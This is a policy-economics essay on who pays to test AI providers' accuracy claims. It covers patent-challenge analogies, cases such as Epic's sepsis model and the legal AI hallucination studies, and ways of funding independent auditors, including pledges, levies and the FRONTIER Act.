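In *Incentives to Challenge and Defend Patents* (2004), Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges compared what each side has at stake. Suppose five companies of equal size pay royalties on a patent. If one of them challenges the patent and wins, it saves only its own royalties, a fifth of the total, while the owner loses all five companies' royalties. The owner therefore has five times as much reason to win as any one challenger, according to a passage in *Why Newegg is Exceptional (And Just Saved You Money!)* (2013), a post on Patent Progress, a technology trade association's blog.

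This affects who wins as well as who sues. IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes Farrell and Merges, who conclude that the side with more at stake tends to have an advantage unrelated to the merits. They reason that companies spend heavily on important patent cases, presumably because spending improves their chances. Users also hesitate to challenge a patent if they expect the owner to punish them for losing. Patent Progress reports that owners often do this by giving much better terms to companies that settle early.

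A deployer that contests a safety claim faces the same imbalance. If discrediting the dosing claim would cost the provider as much as the 40 hospitals would gain in total, the provider would have $1.2 million at stake, compared with $30,000 for one hospital. The provider could afford to hire several statisticians to attack the hospital's method, and the hospital would struggle to pay for a response.

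The retailer Newegg fought a patent suit even though other companies would benefit too. Soverain claimed that its patents covered the online shopping cart, and it had cases pending against more than 30 companies, including eBay and Walgreens. Newegg refused to settle, lost at trial and won on appeal, which spared the others the expense of fighting the same patents. It had a policy of never negotiating with companies that make their money from patent lawsuits. Patent Progress suggests that this policy may have been a calculated attempt to deter future suits. If so, Newegg stood to gain something that the other defendants could not share. A deployer known for testing its suppliers' claims might likewise get more careful claims from them.

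Some users may not want a weak patent struck down. In *How Strong Are Weak Patents?*, Farrell and Shapiro (2005) modelled competing companies that all license the same patent. The owner can charge them a high royalty on each sale and persuade them to accept it with an upfront payment. The companies benefit from the payment, but their customers pay higher prices and would be better off if someone took the patent to court. Similarly, an AI provider could give a discount to hospitals that raise doubts about a model, while their patients would still face the wrong doses.

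### Where the parallel fails

In some ways a patent challenger is better off than a deployer. If a court finds a US patent invalid, that finding binds the owner everywhere (Merges, *Patents, Validity Challenges, and Private Ordering*, 2023). If the challenger loses, another company can still challenge the patent. No such rule applies to a hospital's test of a safety claim. The provider can dispute the result, ignore it or release a new version with a new claim, so the other 39 hospitals cannot count on benefiting as much from the first one's success.

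American law also protects a patent owner's customers when they challenge the patent. In *Lear v. Adkins* (1969), the Supreme Court let companies challenge patents they had licensed, partly because licensees may be the only people with enough money at stake to do it. A contract cannot take this right away, and since 2007 a licensee has been able to sue without giving up its licence. An AI provider's customers have much weaker protection, and some can lose their accounts even if they have broken no rule.

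Patent challengers can also use inter partes review instead of going to court. Congress created this procedure in 2011, and it lets specialist judges at the Patent Office decide whether a patent is valid. Lawyers put the cost at about $324,000, compared with $1 million to $2 million in court. Merges cites research showing that courts used to strike down about 80 patents a year because of earlier inventions, and that the Patent Office's judges went on to strike down about 280 a year on the same grounds. Others can still free-ride on a challenge, but the challenger pays much less.

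Officials can close such a route, though. *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (Lemley, 2026) reports that since February 2025 the Patent Office's leaders have turned down nearly 75% of requests for review without considering their merits. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, strongly opposes the change and considers much of it illegal. Two years earlier, Merges had argued that challenges were now so easy that patent owners should be free to bar their licensees from bringing them. Anyone who gives up a contractual right to test an AI model because they expect a regulator to check it could find that the regulator's policy changes just as quickly.

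The incentives also differ from those in patent cases. A company sued by a patent owner must either fight or pay, whereas a hospital can keep using a model and do nothing. Every dollar a patent user saves in royalties is also a dollar the owner loses, but a hospital that avoids dosing errors takes nothing from the provider. If the provider can fix the problem cheaply and keep its customers, it may lose far less than the hospitals gain and have little reason to fight.

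Lawmakers can also reward the challenger directly. A generic drug maker that defeats a patent can get 180 days of sales without competition from other generic makers. *Patent Invalidity Versus Noninfringement* (2013) proposes a broader remedy, under which a company that invalidates a patent could sue competitors for a share of what they gained.

A rule of this kind would help less with the dosing test than it seems to. Suppose a hospital that refuted the claim could bill each of the other 39 for $5,000, an equal share of the test's cost. It would recover $195,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. With a one-in-five chance of success, its expected return, including its own savings, would be $69,000 on a $200,000 test. It would need at least a 58% chance of success to break even. Charging only for successful challenges therefore encourages hospitals to challenge claims that already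 look false, but not claims that nobody can judge without a test.

### Large customers, reputation and repeated tests

Deployers are rarely all the same size, so the example of 40 equal hospitals understates the chance that one will pay alone. If the total gain were still $1.2 million but one hospital chain accounted for a quarter of it, that chain would gain $300,000. It could buy the $200,000 test and come out $100,000 ahead, while the other 39 hospitals shared $900,000 in benefits without paying. Olson described this pattern as the small exploiting the great.

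However, the chain gains from knowing the result, not from publishing it, and may prefer a private fix or a lower price to a public dispute. Merges describes an equivalent in patent law, where a patent remains in force against everyone else if its owner settles with a challenger. A large customer therefore makes it more likely that somebody will test the claim, but not necessarily that anyone will dispute it publicly. Smaller deployers relying on a large one should find out whether it has any reason to publish.

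Providers also have reputations to protect. One that sells to the same hospitals year after year has good reason not to publish figures that will embarrass it later, even if no regulator is watching. Concern for reputation works best at preventing false claims when customers can see the fault, such as a service that keeps going down. Pharmacists are unlikely to notice the difference between a 1% and a 2% error rate in daily use, so a false claim about dosing errors hurts the provider's reputation only if somebody runs a proper test.

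If each of the 40 hospitals gains $500,000, the formula gives a slightly better than even chance that someone tests the false claim and catches it, which might well make a provider careful. But if each gains only $30,000 and they can't share the cost of testing, the provider has little to fear. Concern for its reputation can add to the effect of testing but can't replace testing.

A second test can also be useful, although the volunteer's dilemma counts it as pure waste. The dosing test has about a 5% chance of wrongly refuting a true claim. If two hospitals ran it independently and accused the provider only when both tests refuted the claim, that risk would fall to about 0.25%. However, they would miss more false claims, since the chance of catching a true error rate of 2% would drop from 90% to 81%. Tests at different hospitals would also show whether the result depended on one hospital's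 questions. The Soverain case shows that a later challenge can succeed after earlier ones fail, because Victoria's Secret and Avon had both fought the company and lost before Newegg won.

However, running separate tests is an expensive way to get a larger sample. A single test large enough to detect a true error rate of 1.5% would cost $490,000. Four separate tests of the original size would gather only somewhat more answers but cost $800,000, because each hospital would pay for its own design and legal advice. A second test would be valuable, but it would be no easier to fund. A hospital that has read the first result already knows most of what it wanted to know, so it has even less reason to spend $200,000 than the first hospital did.

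## Who has paid for challenges so far: hospitals, universities and rivals

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records at many American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That June, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital was one of those customers, published what they described as the first independent test of the model.

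### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's documents put the model's "area under the curve" at 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would result in 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

The researchers compared the model's scores with what happened in about 38,500 stays at Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert level the hospital had chosen, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all patients, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight of them to find one case.

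Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition meant little to hospitals or patients.

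Epic replied that Michigan had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first, and had chosen a low alert level that suits a team wanting to catch as many cases as possible. Raising the alert level would have produced fewer false alarms but more missed cases. It could not have improved the area under the curve of 0.63, because that measure covers every possible alert level.

Michigan's researchers did the work using scores and records the hospital already had, so it probably cost far less per patient than the dosing test, which needs a specialist to grade every answer. The other 169 customers could read the result for free.

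Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022. It uses the international definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. The study may not have prompted the rebuild, because Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun the work in February 2021, four months before the study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

Andrew Wong and Singh, who both worked on the 2021 study, later helped test the new model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's.

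| Who measured the area under the curve | Original model | Rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 | not yet released |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time the results broadly matched Epic's own, but all four systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the test gives little evidence of how it would perform at a hospital that skips this step. False alarms also remained common. A hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours.

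The original model did much better at some of the four systems than at others, which suggests that Michigan's 0.63 partly reflected local conditions. An earlier study of nine hospitals, which the university describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also looked into why the model's performance varied between hospitals. A hospital that relied on Michigan's result could therefore misjudge how well the model works for its own patients, though it would at least know that Epic's figure needed checking.

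Many customers don't seem to have acted on the finding. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model and 95 were using the rebuilt one.

Epic has benefited from its customers' tests as well. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review by Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model averaged 0.65. Epic answered that most of the studies covered its older models, and cited the four-system test, which its customers had run, as independent validation of the current model.

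Hospitals appear to be testing more. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a survey by the US government's office for health technology (ONC), 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 said they had checked at least some of their models for accuracy. The share that had checked all or most of them rose from 63% to 71% in a year. Larger hospitals and members of hospital chains were more likely to test, as one would expect if a test costs about the same for every hospital.

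The survey did not measure how good the tests were, and hospitals seem to publish few of them. The Northwell reviewers found their 22 studies by searching more than seven years of medical literature. Hospitals may soon need their own tests more, because ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would drop its requirements for "model cards", which describe the AI models that come with records software. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI were using models from their records company in 2025.

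### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

American judges have punished lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT made up. The two companies that dominate US legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, offered AI tools that were supposed to prevent this. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Both companies were at least partly downstream providers. Thomson Reuters' main tool, for example, appears to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.

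Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found no published evidence behind these claims and tested them. The team, mostly from Stanford University, compiled 202 legal questions and registered them in advance. Some came from bar exams. Others concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, and a few included a false premise to test whether the tool would correct it. The researchers typed in the questions by hand and read every answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

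LexisNexis's tool answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about one in six. In one answer, it described a court decision as good law and supported this by citing the case that had overturned the decision. The link led to a real document, so LexisNexis could call the citation "hallucination-free" in a narrow sense, but a lawyer who trusted the answer would have been wrong about the law.

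Thomson Reuters had turned down the researchers' three requests for access to its main tool, AI-Assisted Research, so they began with a narrower product, Ask Practical Law AI. It failed to give a complete answer to more than 60% of the questions. The company objected in *AI on Trial* that it had never meant this product for such research. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study quoted an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations without mentioning that he was talking about AI-Assisted Research. Both criticisms were fair, although the company had denied the researchers access to that tool.

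The company then let them use AI-Assisted Research, which it had called "the right tool for this work" in a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions, about twice as often as either of the others, and answered 42% accurately. With 202 questions, the margin of error on the 33% is about 6.5 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap between that rate and "nearly zero".

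According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Magesh and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult questions and acknowledged that these might not match the usual mix. Both accuracy figures could therefore be right, just as a test with too many questions about children's doses could make a true dosing claim look false. Only Thomson Reuters has records of what its customers ask.

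The objection that the questions were difficult is a weaker defense for LexisNexis, because a promise of 100% covers hard questions too and a single counterexample refutes it. After the tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool with a more careful statement: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The researchers did not test that version. The 2025 version of *Hallucination-Free?* still reports hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, although the companies had been changing their products since the spring of 2024.

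### Benchmarks that companies could leave

Law firms were also testing these tools, each at its own expense. Nikki Shaver, who heads the market-analysis company Legaltech Hub, said in its *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* that firms were doing "a ton of work" just to find out whether products worked. Legaltech Hub ran one test for everybody with Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Eight law firms supplied more than 500 sample tasks with reference answers, and the results came out in February 2025.

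Vals tested only products whose makers agreed to take part, and it let them withdraw from any task before publication. LexisNexis pulled out of all three of its tasks after Vals had written the report. Harvey and vLex each withdrew from one task. A company that expected a bad score could leave, so the published scores probably make the market look better than it is. Vals also disclosed that at least one participant was its customer.

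Thomson Reuters entered its CoCounsel assistant in four of the seven tasks, and CoCounsel beat the human lawyers in three of them. In *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, the company advertised that CoCounsel had outperformed other companies "in core tasks like document summarization". CoCounsel came top only in summarisation, while Harvey came top in five tasks.

Vals left legal research, the subject of the Stanford study, for a separate report in October 2025. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports accuracy scores of 79% to 81% for ChatGPT and three legal products from smaller companies, and 71% for lawyers working without generative AI. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. vLex agreed to take part but then withdrew, saying the test did not suit tools built for large organisations.

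Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) suggests that well-known companies have more to lose from a comparison, even if they fall short by only 1%. It also reports a complaint that the scores were out of date because three months had passed between the tests and publication. The complaint is reasonable, but the smaller companies faced the same delay and stayed in. Lawyers got new figures for several products, but not for the ones most of them used. They had figures for those products from Stanford because Magesh and colleagues published over Thomson Reuters' objections.

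### A disputed score for a general-purpose model

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

Epoch said that OpenAI might have given the model more computing power or used a different selection of problems. Epoch's result therefore did not prove the earlier figure false, but customers now knew not to expect that performance from the model they could actually use. The test's funding was unusual because OpenAI had paid to create FrontierMath, the benchmark Epoch used, and anyone choosing a model got the lower figure for free.

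### Why a rival gains more, and when it stays quiet

A hospital that refutes a false claim avoids only its own losses, whereas a competing company can win the customers who leave. Suppose a company that also sells a dosing model thinks that refuting the 1% claim would bring it ten of the 40 hospitals, each worth $150,000 in profit. With a one-in-five chance of success, its expected gain is $300,000, more than the $200,000 the test costs. But if four competitors shared those ten hospitals equally, each could expect only $75,000, so each would have a reason to wait for another to pay for the test. A rival therefore has the strongest incentive when it expects to win most of the customers who leave.

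American law also lets a company sue a competitor whose false advertising has harmed its sales or reputation. Under the Lanham Act, the company can seek damages and ask a court to stop the advertisements. Customers cannot sue under the act, and in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) the Supreme Court explained that this includes a business that a supplier has misled into buying an inferior product. A hospital that bought a model because of a false accuracy figure would have to sue on other grounds.

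Rivals can also complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's watchdog. NAD asks the advertiser for evidence for its claim, so a challenger may not need to pay for a full test. In court, the challenger has to prove that the claim is false or misleading. NAD cannot force a company to comply, but it can refer the case to the government if the company refuses.

Companies use this route often. BBB National Programs, which runs NAD, describes big brands challenging smaller ones and smaller brands challenging big ones in its *Annual Report National Advertising Division 2025* (2026). Cases about AI are still few. National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026) identifies a 2025 decision as the only one in which NAD directly evaluated claims about AI. In *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (June 2026), Mon counted four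 AI inquiries in 12 months.

NAD itself, not a rival, opened the inquiry into SafelyYou, according to *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, an account of the case by the law firm Kilpatrick. SafelyYou sells an AI system that detects falls in care homes and advertised "over 99% accuracy". The account says that NAD often opens inquiries itself when consumers cannot easily check a health or safety claim. The inquiry that Mon describes concerned Kami Vision, which also sells AI fall detection. A company in that market has an obvious commercial reason to attack a competitor's accuracy figure, but it would need to be confident in its own.

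The legal research market shows the same difficulty more clearly. LexisNexis began its promise of hallucination-free citations with "Unlike other vendors", which came close to naming Thomson Reuters, the other dominant company in the market. Thomson Reuters therefore stood to gain the most from disproving the claim. But it was telling its own customers that it avoided hallucinations, so a complaint would have invited one in return, and lawyers might have concluded that neither product was safe to use.

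A company takes less risk if it lets someone else run the test and then advertises the favourable part. LexisNexis publicised the first Stanford results in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, announcing that its tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters' product. The same study had also found that LexisNexis overstated its own promise. A rival mainly wants to look better than its competitor, and it can do that even when both have made false claims.

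### What the challengers wanted, and what nobody recorded

Michigan's motives are hard to separate. The hospital was using the sepsis model on its own patients, so it had a practical reason to check whether it worked, and the researchers also got an article in a leading medical journal. They do not seem to have wanted to embarrass Epic, since Wong and Singh later reported that the new model was better.

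Stanford's researchers had less direct use for their answer, and publication mattered more to them. Academic journals prefer surprising results about well-known products, so researchers seeking publication are unlikely to test an obscure product or repeat the same test every time a provider releases an update. Law firms needed the answers for their own purchasing, but four of the eight that helped Vals chose to remain anonymous. In the experiments by Bergstrom and colleagues, people gave more readily when their names would be public, but firms that buy from the companies being tested may prefer not to be named.

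The published cases probably exaggerate how often AI companies get their figures wrong. Suppose 100 hospitals each test a different claim and 20 find it false. If 10 of those 20 publish, but only 4 of the other 80 do, about 71% of the published claims will be false, compared with 20% of all those tested.

The cases also cannot show how many challenges never happened. A hospital has no reason to announce that it decided against a test because it was too expensive or too likely to annoy a supplier, or that it got a bad result and quietly switched the model off. To outsiders, such hospitals look the same as one that has checked the model and is happy with it. In 2020, hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's model, but someone looking for an independent challenge to its accuracy figures would have found none.

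## Raising a common fund and choosing who controls it

If each of the 40 hospitals in the dosing example paid $5,000, they could buy the $200,000 test, and each would come out $25,000 ahead. But someone would have to collect the money from hospitals that expect to read the result whether or not they pay. The hospitals would also want an auditor with no reason to please the provider, and that depends heavily on who hires and pays the auditor.

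Providers, donors, governments or insurers could pay instead. Whoever pays, some people can still benefit without contributing, and the payer usually gets a say in who does the audit.

| Source of money | Who can still free-ride | Who picks the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary dues | Any deployer that does not join | The members, usually through a committee |
| Threshold pledge | Deployers that leave the signing to others | Whoever drafts the pledge |
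| Compulsory levy on providers | Providers that the law does not reach | The fund or regulator that spends the money |
| Philanthropy | Every provider and every user | The donor, or the evaluator it supports |
| Public budget | Users in other countries | Government officials |
| Insurers | Insurers that do not contribute | The insurers that do |

### Dues and threshold pledges

An association can pay for tests out of voluntary dues, but any member can leave, save its $5,000 and still read what the association publishes. If ten of the 40 hospitals left, the dues would bring in only $150,000, and the remaining 30 would have to pay more or settle for a smaller test. Olson thought such associations survive mainly by offering something only members can have. For example, a hospital association could give only its members the dosing questions to try on other models. But reserving more for members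 would make the test less useful to everyone else.

A threshold pledge protects contributors from paying for a test that never happens. Suppose each hospital can pledge $10,000, and the pledges bind only if at least 20 hospitals sign. Any money beyond $200,000 goes towards testing the model's next version. Each hospital values the result at $30,000, so its gain depends on the others as follows:

| Other hospitals that sign | Gain from signing | Gain from staying out |
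|---|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly 19 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 20 or more | $20,000 | $30,000 |

A hospital gains from signing only if exactly 19 others sign. If it expects more than 19, it saves $10,000 by staying out. If it expects fewer, it gains nothing by signing and would still need approval from its lawyers and finance department, so it probably won't sign.

If the hospitals can't coordinate and are all equally likely to sign, the situation is stable when signing and staying out are worth the same on average:

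**$20,000 × P(exactly 19 others sign) = $10,000 × P(20 or more others sign)**

This holds when each hospital has about a 43% chance of signing. The pledge then reaches 20 signatures only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the hospitals keep their money and miss out on $1.2 million of benefit.

Raising the threshold makes free-riding harder. If all 40 hospitals had to sign, at $5,000 each, none could rely on the others to pay. But a single refusal would prevent the test, and with 40 hospitals, at least one is likely to be changing supplier or arguing about the wording.

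The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a different remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). The organiser promises to pay everyone who signed a bonus if the pledge fails. With a $5,000 bonus, a hospital that expects 18 or fewer others to sign would gain $5,000 by signing instead of nothing, so it has a reason to sign even though it expects the pledge to fail. By the same calculation as before, each hospital's chance of signing rises to about 49%, and the pledge succeeds about 52% of the time. A $1,000 bonus would raise the success rate only to about 35%.

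Some hospitals would still hold back, because the bonus doesn't change the bottom row of the table. The bonus works best when the plan goes ahead only if every hospital signs. A hospital that signs then gets $25,000 if all the others sign and $5,000 otherwise, so signing is its best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, which explains the word in Tabarrok's title.

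Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested the idea in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021). People in a laboratory could contribute to projects that went ahead only if contributions reached a target. Refund bonuses raised the success rate by half or more. Paying them only to early contributors worked as well as paying them to everybody, and cost less. This is encouraging, but the people in the experiment knew what a successful project would be worth to them, whereas a hospital can only guess what it would gain from the dosing test.

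Somebody also has to guarantee the bonus. If 19 hospitals signed, the organiser would owe them $95,000 and there would be no test. Tabarrok had in mind an entrepreneur who charges slightly more than the project costs and keeps the difference when it succeeds. A testing company could do this, but it would then have a reason to oversell the test. A foundation might be a better guarantor, since a promise of $95,000 that it may never have to pay could bring in $200,000 from the hospitals.

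Whoever drafts the pledge chooses the auditor, and hospitals that dislike the choice can refuse to sign. The pledge should also commit everyone to publishing the result, whatever it is. Otherwise the organiser could collect the hospitals' money, find that the claim was false and agree to keep quiet in exchange for a discount from the provider.

### Making the providers pay

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Tech Policy Press published a proposal in July 2025 that uses the TÜV as a model for an AI Assessment Fund. The boiler owners had an easier problem than the hospitals, because each presumably paid for an inspection of his own boiler.

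Under the proposal, the leading AI companies, rather than their customers, would pay into the fund. Each would give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. Even $10 million would buy 50 tests the size of the dosing test, or 16 to 33 of the most basic audits that Brundage and colleagues priced. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would choose and pay the assessors. It would rotate assessors after a set period so that none grew too close to one company.

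The contributions would be voluntary, however, so a company that expected embarrassing results could decline, as LexisNexis did when it pulled out of the Vals benchmark. A law could make contributions compulsory. Providers would probably pass much of the cost to their customers, so each hospital would pay roughly in proportion to how much it used the model. No hospital would have to decide whether to contribute, which avoids the problem that defeats dues and pledges. A levy would still miss providers beyond the law's reach, and the companies would lobby over who ran the fund.

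Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could support a substantial expansion of AI auditing. In an appendix on alternatives to having the audited company choose and pay its auditor, they also suggest a pool of money run by a regulator, payments from insurers, payments from business users in high-stakes or regulated sectors, and mixtures of these. The hospitals would be among the business users. They give most attention to insurers and regulators, because neither has an interest in keeping the audited company happy. But they say evidence on how well these models work is limited, and they recommend more research rather than any one model.

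### What donors and governments pay for now

Most organisations that assess AI models are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own, relies on donations. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a programme that gathers large gifts from several donors. It has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models.

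The AI Safety Fund, which gives research grants, is small by the industry's standards. It started in October 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Under the 0.05% proposal, a single company at the bottom of the range would give that much every year. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund at first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four companies founded, later took over, so the fund is not an obvious source of money for disputing one of their claims.

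In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced models. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year from the government, while its American counterpart had substantially less.

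When donors or taxpayers fund the testing, everyone else benefits without paying. British taxpayers, for example, pay for findings about models that people use all over the world. They may not mind, but donors and officials then choose which claims to test. Many of them care most about catastrophic risks and may never make a 2% error rate on dosing questions a top priority.

Independent funding does not make an evaluator fully independent either. METR and Apollo still depend on the providers for access to unreleased models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead providers to withdraw that access.

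A government can require access as well as pay for the work. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine US auditing systems to see when officials do the auditing themselves. They found more public involvement where the information is sensitive, checking is expensive, the risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. For instance, officials take part in every stage of certifying aircraft, but they leave radio equipment testing to private auditors, whom they supervise.

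Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models and leave much of the rest to a supervised private market. They would fund this through taxes and industry fees, and they think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. They compared what governments have chosen to do in other industries but did not measure whether those choices worked.

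### What happens when companies choose their own auditors

The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required many polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules.

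The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and engineers repeated a random 20% of their readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit, just below it. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and were more honest in the reformed one, so the difference was not just due to hiring better people. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by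 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the drop coming from the worst polluters.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the random assignment and how much from the pay or the repeat readings. An AI fund that chose and paid assessors but never checked their work would copy only part of the reform.

The random assignment would also be hard to copy. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure the same pollutants against the same limits. AI evaluators are few and specialised, so if a fund needs a test for deception, there may be only one or two suitable evaluators to draw from. Repeat checks are easier to copy. At $100 an answer, a second team could regrade a random fifth of the 1,180 dosing answers for about $24,000.

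John Moody began rating American railway bonds in 1909 and sold his ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, the main credit rating agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and the public could see the ratings for free.

Nobody has settled why the rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Lawrence White gives several possible reasons in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010). Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share the agencies' manuals without paying. The collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 had frightened investors, so issuers became more willing to pay for reassurance. Financial rules also pushed banks and other institutions towards highly rated bonds, so issuers needed ratings to sell to them.

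The explanations point to different risks for AI. If photocopying was the main cause, a system in which users paid failed because investors could free-ride, and a fund that relies on hospitals could fail for the same reason, since a dosing result is even easier to pass on than a manual. If the rules were the main cause, the danger lies in requiring companies to obtain a certificate while letting them choose who issues it.

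The evidence about the effects of the switch is clearer. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, so for a few years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while it still charged investors. After it switched, the gap disappeared, and S&P's ratings rose mainly where it could expect larger fees or where the bonds were riskier. This suggests that who paid influenced the ratings, though it doesn't prove that the higher ratings were wrong, because S&P might have been too strict before.

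### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check how AI developers manage risk. A developer would have to hire one if, over the previous three years, it had taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

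The developer would choose its IVO from the licensed ones. The bill has no clause on who pays the IVO, but a company that hires an auditor normally pays it. The bill has more explicit rules for a separate yearly audit of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer may pay that auditor, but the payment may not depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. For IVOs, the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That post would be new, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main backers.

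A developer would find it hard to hide a bad report. The IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have to publish a copy within 30 days, with trade secrets and other sensitive details redacted, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

But the reports would help little with the dosing claim. IVOs would examine catastrophic risks, which the bill limits to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that gave the wrong dose to one patient at a time would not qualify, however many patients it harmed. The bill would also restrict state laws on frontier AI safety. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, which the Midas Project used against OpenAI, as one of those laws.

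*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by a law professor (Weil, 2026), makes the main objection. An IVO that depends on repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and a developer can shop around for one that does. Supporters expect competition to improve verifiers' methods, but Weil thinks it would make verifiers more lenient, as it did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

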